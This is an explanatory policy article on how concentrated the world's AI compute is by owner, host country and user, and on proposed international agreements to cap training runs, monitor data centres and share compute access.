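# International agreements to limit the concentration of AI compute and share access to it

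## Who holds the world's AI compute and how concentration is measured

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from specialised chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia, which companies install in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. A few American companies own most of the world's supply, and most of that supply is in the United States. Researchers and policy groups have drafted international agreements that would change, or at least manage, this distribution. Some would cap the compute that a country or developer may hold or use. Others would give those with little compute a share of the chips, machine time or finished models, and some drafts do both. Any such agreement requires measuring who holds how much compute, and the result depends heavily on what is counted.

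Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, chips process an enormous body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference runs the finished model, and every answer to a user takes a little compute. The balance between the two shifts from year to year. Most public data on AI compute come from Epoch AI, a research institute. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024 a larger share had gone to research and development, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

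The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In the database behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a model's total includes its initial training and later fine-tuning, and a combined multiply-and-add counts as two operations. The largest run for which Epoch AI had a figure in mid-2026 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI).

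FLOP measure total work done, so a stock of chips is measured by its speed instead, usually in H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a rated peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). To convert a stock of another chip, Epoch AI divides that chip's peak rate by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. At the rated peak, one H100 would take about 8,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 would take about a month. Real runs take longer because no cluster sustains its rated peak.

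H100e is a crude unit. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which usually depends more on a chip's arithmetic speed than on its memory. Inference depends more on memory and on the links between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Inspectors counting only H100e would have missed a good part of that growth.

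### Which companies own the chips

Concentration can mean that few companies own the chips, that those companies are based in few countries, or that the chips are located in few countries. The best public evidence on company ownership is Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and the dataset behind it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American "hyperscalers" that run the largest data centre operations, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that was in its own TPU chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had fallen over time.

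No company publishes a full inventory of its AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates holdings from financial data. It uses chip sellers' revenue and average prices to estimate total sales of each chip, then splits those sales among the buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated each customer's share, and Epoch adjusts their estimates until they fit both Nvidia's disclosures and the buyers' capital spending. It assigns Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to the companies that designed them, and every Huawei chip to China. The published numbers are medians from a simulation, and their ranges can be wide, such as 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e for Google's TPUs.

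Epoch's dataset has sizeable gaps. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners whom Epoch cannot list in full. Many are "neoclouds", smaller firms that rent out AI chips, and some run national projects with government backing. The dataset also leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. The figure for China excludes smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. In April 2026, Epoch corrected a double count of Oracle's Nvidia chips, which lowered the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%, roughly as much as it had recorded for all of China (Epoch AI, 2026).

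Smuggling affects China's share more than the overall distribution of compute. A later Epoch report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Against a world stock of about 20 million, the median would raise China's share from 5% to between 8 and 9%, while the low and high estimates would put it at about 7% and 13%. Even at 13%, China would have only about half as much compute as Google owns.

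### Why the country shares disagree

Older figures that still circulate put 75% of compute in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. They come from a different Epoch dataset, which lists individual chip clusters by location. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI* estimates that the dataset covers 10 to 20% of the performance of the world's clusters. The shares therefore depend a good deal on which clusters were found. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

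Newer estimates of where chips are located have stronger evidence behind them. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022. It put 72% of the compute in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The method works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records capture the chips when they cross a border, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The United States received 78% of the compute that buyers acquired in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18%, because many of its chips are weaker models.

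Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute include 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%, depending on what is counted and which data are used. The 5% figure covers compute that Chinese companies had bought through official channels by the end of 2025, while the 10% figure covers compute that reached Chinese territory. The 15% figure comes from an earlier and less complete list, and the 18% figure does not account for how fast each chip is.

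The American share differs less between ownership and location. The five hyperscalers, the neocloud CoreWeave (about 4%) and SpaceXAI (about 3%) are all headquartered in the United States and together hold at least 78% of compute, while 72% is on American territory. The gap is consistent with hyperscalers building abroad, but the two datasets differ too much in method to give a reliable measure of its size. There is no comparable ownership figure for the European Union because Epoch counts European companies under "Other".

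These shares go out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Google's design partner Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the world stock at the end of 2025. Google will not own all of the new TPUs, because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has ordered $21 billion worth for itself.

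### Owner, host and user

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it, and a third may own the building. At Abilene in Texas, the data-centre developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI knows of no OpenAI stake in the site or the chips. In Memphis, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a larger data centre nearby for up to $15 billion a year.

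Counting by user therefore gives a different ranking. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that DeepMind may have used more. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the machines they use, while Google owned three times as much compute as DeepMind used. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents machines to outside customers and also runs Google's Gemini models for corporate clients. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems.

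Together the five laboratories used less than half of the world's running compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Use could become far more concentrated even if ownership did not change. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with a combined 20% and grew a third faster than the world as a whole, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. This calculation is only an illustration, but OpenAI did grow at about that pace through 2025.

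Estimates of how much compute is running also depend on the assumed installation delay. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI puts the working stock at about 16 million if the delay is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. Some chips wait much longer for other reasons. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100e, so this stock would nearly equal Epoch's median estimate of the total that smugglers had brought in.

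Compute use is also hard to attribute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own machines, and OpenAI may have no control over that capacity. The choice to count such compute under the developer or the cloud company changes a developer's total by around 10 to 25%, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

Compute is also hard to assign to a country when the chips' owner, host and user are in different countries. Oracle, an American company, owns chips that it rents to Chinese customers from data centres reportedly outside China. The American, Chinese and host governments each have some hold on the chips, and it is not obvious whose total should include them. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found the same problem across the whole AI supply chain. They linked companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but found only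 one position on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they found one position by headquarters and four by territory. They stress that neither link establishes by itself that a government is in control. If a treaty limited "a party's compute" without defining the term, the parties would have to argue over whose total included each rented data centre.

### Three measures, worked on these numbers

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest holder's share of the total, which doesn't reflect how the rest is divided. The leader-to-follower ratio divides the largest holding by the second largest. This suits a rivalry between two states, but the result depends heavily on the estimate for the weaker side. The Herfindahl index includes every holder by adding up the squares of their shares. It ranges from nearly 0, for a great many tiny holders, to 1 for a monopoly.

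For companies the index needs a few more figures. longform.social, reposting press coverage of Epoch's data, has Microsoft at just under 3.5 million H100e, Amazon at roughly 2.5 million, Meta at 2.25 million and Oracle at just over 1 million. On a total of 20 million, and with CoreWeave and SpaceXAI added, the sum is

0.25² + 0.17² + 0.125² + 0.11² + 0.05² + 0.04² + 0.03² ≈ 0.12.

Chinese companies and "Other" hold the remaining 22% or so. If hundreds of small owners divide that share, they add almost nothing to the index. Counting all Chinese companies as one owner and all of "Other" as another would raise the index to 0.16, but that is an extreme case because "Other" includes dozens of neoclouds. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same value, which here is between six and eight.

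| What is counted | Largest share | Leader-to-follower ratio | Herfindahl index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owning company, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | 1.4 (Google to Microsoft) | 0.12–0.16 |
| Country of owner's headquarters, end of 2025 | United States, at least 78% | about 15 (to China, smuggled chips excluded) | at least 0.61 |
| Country where the chips ended up, since 2022 | United States, 72% | about 7 (to China) | 0.53–0.56 |
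| Developer using the compute, end of 2025 | OpenAI, about 11% | 1.1 (OpenAI to Google DeepMind) | at least 0.03 |

(The user row takes 16 million H100e as the running total. Its index is only a floor, because more than half of the compute has no named user.)

Compute is an oligopoly with several strong rivals among companies, but it is close to a monopoly among countries, where an index of 0.53 corresponds to fewer than two equal holders. People who worry about one company getting too far ahead and people who worry about one state doing so can therefore reasonably reach different conclusions from the same distribution of chips.

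The ratio of US to Chinese compute varies the most of these figures. It is 5 on the old cluster list, 7 by location and 15 by headquarters. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips to China's total lowers the headquarters ratio to about 9. If a treaty allowed the leader eight times the follower's compute, the United States would comply if inspectors counted by location but would be in breach if they counted by headquarters.

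As of December 2026, no international treaty that limits AI compute by owner, host or user is known to be in force. The export controls that keep many advanced chips out of China are US law, and the US government can tighten or loosen them on its own.

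## Why concentrated compute may threaten stability or protect it

The United States has between five and fifteen times as much AI compute as China, depending on how one counts. Some researchers fear that a gap this wide will push the weaker side into war or a reckless race. Others think that closing the gap would be more dangerous. Much of the disagreement is about whether a lead in compute grows or fades over time.

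### Whether a compute lead grows

The argument against concentration starts from a feedback loop. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and more AI systems that do research, which produces better AI and speeds up the next round. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that such a loop could quickly change the balance of power between states, and that countries that are behind might be practically unable to catch up while the loop lasted.

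By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. Most of it comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

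The size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and its estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other laboratories' models. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. AI research assistants were not the only cause of recent gains. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found faster progress on three of four measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

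A simple formula gives a rough idea of what a compute lead is worth once AI does the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that discovery depends about equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Because the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, labour must become four to nine times as productive for discoveries to come two to three times as fast. Cotra guesses that the productivity gain at Anthropic is closer to ten, because easy ideas run out sooner, and staff there informally report about twelve. Suppose two countries have equally good researchers, but one has seven times the compute, which is the American lead over China when chips are counted by location. If humans do all the research, the leader makes discoveries √7, or about 2.6, times as fast.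 If AI systems do it, the leader also has seven times the labour, so it makes discoveries seven times as fast. This ignores diminishing returns and assumes that both countries have equally good AI and give research the same fraction of their chips, but automated research still clearly makes a compute lead more valuable.

METR compared Anthropic only with its own past, so its finding does not show whether the leader is pulling away from its rivals. If every developer sped up equally, a six-month lead would stay at six months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the leader's relative advantage in capability could still grow. If capability doubled every 12 months, a developer six months ahead would always be about 1.4 times as capable. But if each doubling took half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on), the leader would be 1.4 times as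 capable after a year, twice as capable after 18 months and nearly five times as capable after 22 and a half. It is conjecture that doublings will keep shortening like this, though METR's finding is a step in that direction.

There is also a serious argument that the advantage from having more compute fades. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models developers with very different budgets and finds that even drastic differences in compute produce only modest differences in loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for some measures of ability, on which poorer developers soon catch up through cheaper hardware and better algorithms. On those measures, export controls only delay a rival. But where ever-higher performance stays valuable, developers that can sustain exponentially growing spending keep abilities that others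 lack, and export controls could preserve the gap. It is not yet clear which kind of ability matters most to a military.

Rivals can also narrow the gap by stealing AI technology. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies soon train systems able to replace their best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the models. Rivals would still need chips to run stolen models, so theft would close the gap in model quality sooner than the gap in the number of copies each side can run.

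### What a rival might do about it

A state that expects a rival's lead to become permanent has a reason to act early. It could attack the rival's data centres or take risks in its own AI programme to get ahead. Aarne and Petrie think both temptations could remain even if an agreement eliminated the danger of humans losing control of AI.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, which suggests they might attack over AI, but it also gives reasons to doubt that they would. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and bombing an American or Chinese data centre would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger of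 an attack would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a rapidly increasing pace.

Disbelief is a weaker safeguard since METR's report, because any government can now read that AI has helped to double an American company's rate of progress. Even so, the claim that a state would attack remains conjecture. (Some strategists want to turn the threat into a deliberate deterrent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.)

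The claim about rushing has more support, at least for companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains that each firm may be reluctant to slow down because it expects a rival to press ahead. But these firms rush partly because they are close competitors. A country with a seventh of the leader's compute may see no chance of winning a race and put its effort into sabotage or theft instead. Narrowing the gap could therefore make that country less tempted to attack but more tempted to race.

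A leader could also try to calm its rivals by promising restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to "trample" its adversaries even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Credible commitment would be very hard if adversaries were sure the United States would gain that advantage and use it against them. In the more realistic case, where they are uncertain, visible restraint might reassure them enough to prevent a war.

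### States with little compute

Most countries could neither attack the leader nor race it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that these countries must choose between dependency and weakness. If a country runs its economy on American or Chinese models, the supplier or its government could copy the country's data, withhold the best versions, worsen the terms of trade or cut off access. If the country limits its use of these models to stay independent, it may fall behind in productivity, science and defence.

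Freely downloadable models may not end a country's dependence on those who control compute. Abecassis and colleagues concede that some of these models nearly match the best closed ones, and put the lag at only three months on certain abilities but more than six months in general. But a licence can restrict how a model is used, and Meta's prohibits most military applications of its Llama models. Governments may also stop companies from releasing models that could serve as weapons, and a country needs chips to run even a free model.

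Compute is concentrated, as this argument assumes, but the threat of a cut-off is mostly a prediction based on how governments restricted nuclear technology and cryptography. Countries can also mix the two strategies, for example by importing models for offices and schools but not for the army.

Dependence is a separate problem from instability. A world in which most countries rented their AI from two suppliers could stay peaceful for a long time, but those countries would have little say in how it was run.

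### The case for few holders

When fewer parties hold compute, a regulator or treaty partner has fewer to watch and persuade. *Meek Models* describes a possible "governance window", a period when large organisations are far ahead of everyone else, so governments can aim rules at those few and the organisations can learn to handle powerful models safely. More competitors may also make the race faster, as they do in the formal model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

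How easy compute is to inspect probably depends more on the number of sites than on the number of owners. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, says about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Inspectors would have little more work if ten companies shared a few such sites than if one company owned them all.

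A leader with a comfortable margin also has time to slow down for safety work. A developer 12 months ahead could spend six months on it and still be in front. This works only if the leader is careful and its lead is secure, and theft could make the lead much smaller than it looks. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If that is right, the leader could slow down first without losing its place, though it might not choose to.

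Wider access would also put dangerous abilities in more hands. Kokotajlo, who favours spreading AI broadly, considers most misuse by weak actors manageable but makes an exception for bioweapons, where attack may be easier than defence. How much concentration helps again depends on whether leads last. If they fade, dangerous abilities will spread anyway, and concentration only gives time to prepare. If they last, a few holders can keep dangerous abilities to themselves, but the same lasting lead can also let them dominate everyone else.

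The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a proposed US-China deal to prevent an intelligence explosion, publish AI research and let other countries reach the frontier. Under the deal, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that if the deal then collapsed into a race, China would be in a much stronger position to win. The deal would let each side destroy the other's new data centres, which could restore a ratio of about ten to one in favour of the United States, but China would keep the published algorithms. Forethought fears that a decisive Chinese advantage would probably lead to a single global dictator, but still thinks that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

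Forethought's larger worry is the total amount of compute. Plan A pauses software progress while compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the pause, and if it failed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. This danger would exist even if one country owned every chip. Sharing compute adds to it because more projects could start an explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another will go first.

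These are forecasts, and so is the assumption that an American victory would be much safer. Whether it would be depends on who controlled the winning AI systems inside the United States.

### Power inside a country

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how the need for obedient soldiers and police limits rulers. Security forces can overthrow a ruler who antagonises them, or stand aside while others do it, and their members can refuse particular orders. AI that does the work of soldiers and police weakens both checks. It could also help a state predict protests and shut them down before they have any effect.

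Companies could also gain this kind of power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a developer using its best systems internally might acquire intelligence analysis and cyberweapons comparable to a state's, without democratic checks. A small group could then stage a coup with AI in place of human conspirators. Power could also shift without a coup if a government came to depend on a company's AI for its most important operations. Companies already have stronger models than the ones they release, as the data from Anthropic showed. The later steps are conjecture, since armies and ministries still depend on people.

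A treaty that equalises compute between states can leave this danger unchanged or make it worse. Suppose four countries each had a quarter of the world's compute, and each put its whole share into a single national project. The Herfindahl index for countries would fall from at least 0.53 to 0.25, a large drop in concentration among states. But the index for owners would rise from between 0.12 and 0.16 to 0.25, and one organisation in each country would control all of its compute.

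Some proposals involve a similar trade-off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out the largest training runs. It accepts that this would cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

Technology used to verify or enforce a treaty could also increase governments' power at home. Aarne and Petrie study flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), proposed secure processors that can enforce rules about how an AI chip runs or prove that it follows them. They warn that if each chip needed an operating licence from the national government, that government could abuse its power over individual users. Accepting a licence from any one of several major states would be safer, because a user's chips would stop working only if all of those states refused.

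Plan A deals with domestic power through separate rules. Unlike a cap on national compute, these rules would let several companies in several countries reach similar levels, and would make developers publish how they train their models and what values they put into them.

### Balance-of-power and sovereignty guarantees

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise that could make a lead in AI less frightening to other states. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead in overall AI capability. States could do this by capping compute, sharing leading models, giving one another a veto over new development or moving frontier work into a joint project. A sovereignty guarantee allows the leading state to pull ahead but forbids it to build anything that would threaten other states' security, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

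The narrower sovereignty guarantee would rule out only threats to nuclear deterrents, such as highly advanced missile defence. It would protect nuclear states and the allies under their nuclear umbrella. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits of this sort in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A broader guarantee would also rule out powerful new non-nuclear offensive weapons, which would give some protection to everyone else.

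Leading countries prefer a sovereignty guarantee because it requires them to concede much less. The United States could promise not to undermine China's deterrent and still keep seven times China's compute, along with most of the economic benefits. A balance-of-power guarantee would require it to give up part of that lead or share its benefits.

Followers have good reason to ask for more. Negotiators can list the dangerous technologies they foresee, but a leader with far better AI may invent others. To rule those out, inspectors would eventually have to monitor the leader's entire research system. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, followers would be far behind in technology and wealth and have much less to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore think followers may use their military and economic leverage early to press for a balance-of-power guarantee. If AI research keeps accelerating,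 followers will have less time to do so.

Even an agreement meant to guarantee a balance of power might fail to preserve it. If the agreement capped only the size of training runs, algorithms would keep improving, and the state with more compute could run more AI researchers to improve them.

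## Limits on training runs, on unmonitored sites and on research use

Most proposed AI treaties nevertheless begin with a training cap, which limits the FLOP anyone may use to train one model, whoever owns the chips. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty for the United States and China to lead and other states to join. The treaty would keep AI short of superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people continued to use existing models.

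### What the MIRI draft limits

Article II sets the FLOP levels, and Article IV sets the rules for each. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Above that level, a developer must first give the treaty's technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP it will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the technical body may grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

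The ban covers training runs far smaller than those at the current frontier. Grok 4 used about 500 times the permitted compute, and even DeepSeek-V3, a much cheaper Chinese model, used three times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit FLOP instead. They set the limit low to allow for better algorithms, which would produce more capable models with the same compute. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which they cite as a precedent, also set limits below what its parties already had and made them scrap dozens of warships.

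A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its initial training. This limit is meant to restrict improvements to models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for download. No treaty could recall those copies, but it could forbid anyone to improve them much, so the draft counts all training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. Because the limit applies to each run, a developer could try to improve an old model through several runs just below it, though each would need the inspectors' approval.

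Article V requires any cluster larger than 16 H100e to be in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to break this rule by accident. The rule also covers a cluster of slower chips if its combined memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s.

### From FLOP to chips and days

The limit on sites is meant to make the limit on training hard to evade. To see how well it does this, one can convert FLOP into time:

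days = FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per chip per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Scher and colleagues take the H100's peak 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion operations a second, and assume 50% utilisation, meaning that the chip sustains half that speed. They consider this utilisation optimistic but realistic. At that rate, one H100 performs about 8.5×10¹⁹ operations in a day (86,400 seconds), so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days.

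| Size of run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) | 2 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 1,000 years | 16 years | 58 days |

The largest unmonitored site would need two years to reach the general ban's threshold, which is slow enough to deter most people. The same site could reach the post-training limit in 73 days, so that limit is much less protected. The operator would be breaking the treaty after the first week, since every run above 10²² FLOP needs approval, but no inspector would be there to notice. Inspectors know where large data centres are, but 100,000 chips could pass the general ban's threshold in under three hours, so someone has to check continuously what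 the chips are doing.

### Earlier and rival caps

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaties that researchers had proposed since 2023. An early one, Miotti and Wasil's global compute cap, would have regulated models above 10²¹ FLOP and banned those above 10²⁴. Bilge's treaty would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5×10²⁵. The "pause button" regime that Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed in 2025 would build FLOP caps into tamper-proof hardware and back them with licences and limits on chip production.

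Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead. National AI safety institutes would set a FLOP threshold and audit every model above it during development. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state responsible would have to pause development. This treaty is probably easier to sign than MIRI's because developers who passed could continue, but it relies on the audits to detect danger. The British institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. MIRI's ban would work without good audits, but it would also stop harmless models.

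### Better algorithms

Barnett (2025) explains that developers can make AI more capable by using more compute or more efficient algorithms. A training cap restricts only the compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, it would take less than six years before a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could produce a model as capable as Grok 4. An unmonitored site that needed two years to train a model when the treaty began would need 27 days to train an equally capable one three years later. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary FLOP about sevenfold.

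Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* finds that efficiency gains let more developers reach a given performance and raise the performance available to each developer. The biggest spenders can use the second effect to stay ahead unless a cap stops them from outspending others on a single model. Under a cap, followers can catch up at the limit, while efficiency gains continue to improve the models that can be trained within it.

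States could keep lowering the threshold. Miotti and Wasil wanted a review at least once a year, but by then the threshold would be three times too high. Heim and Koessler suggest a review every couple of months, which would limit the excess to about 20%. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can make an urgent change at once, but it lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. Either country could therefore block a cut that hurt its own companies. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article XIII lets the technical body test new models in secret to provide evidence for these decisions.

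However, the limits could not keep falling for long. If they fell threefold a year, the threshold for banned training runs would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in just over four years, and the largest site allowed to go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100e to less than one H100e within three years. An H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would soon have to monitor people's homes.

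For this reason Article VIII also restricts research that would make training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but see no alternative. They think it can be enforced because few people can do the work. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and states could interview them and track where they work. This argument is less convincing now than it was in 2025, because METR has since found that AI assistance was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small hidden team with good AI systems could therefore get more done than a team of the same size without them.

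### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also divide a large run among many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $50 million, which is trivial for a state and within reach of many companies. If they worked as efficiently as one cluster, they could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. They would be less efficient because chips in a training run exchange a lot of data and ordinary internet links are slow, but even at a tenth of that efficiency the run would take 73 days.

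The MIRI draft has rules against splitting a training run across small unmonitored sites, but detecting violations is harder than prohibiting them. The draft counts chips as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they work on the same job, wherever they are. Its memory limit restricts how large a model each small site can hold, and Article VIII covers research on distributed training that could take place outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but those below 100 may be quite difficult. They would let the technical body halve the limit to 8 H100e, which would double the number of sites a cheat needed but also the number of small clusters inspectors had to find.

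### More use of inference

A training cap doesn't count inference. Developers can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies, and the world's capacity for inference has been growing faster than its raw compute. Inference can also produce training data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on text written by stronger models among the ways that developers with few chips try to catch up. Under the MIRI draft, large models trained before the treaty could generate training data for small new ones, and inspectors would see that data only if the new run exceeded 10²² FLOP.

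Scher and colleagues accept the risk because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough for their inference to advance superintelligence much. They add that states will have to control inference too once AI can substantially automate its own development. The conference version (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, July 2026) still described the agreement as technically sufficient if states adopted it at once. METR's report, published later that year, makes that judgement hard to maintain without controls on inference.

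Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of that acceleration. He argues that a company with faster researchers will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that AI's own share falls below half once this extra compute is counted. On either view, limits on companies' research compute would address something that a training cap misses.

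### Limits on the research share

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes capping the fraction of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours to a common unit such as H100 equivalents (H100e), and record whether each job was capability work. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

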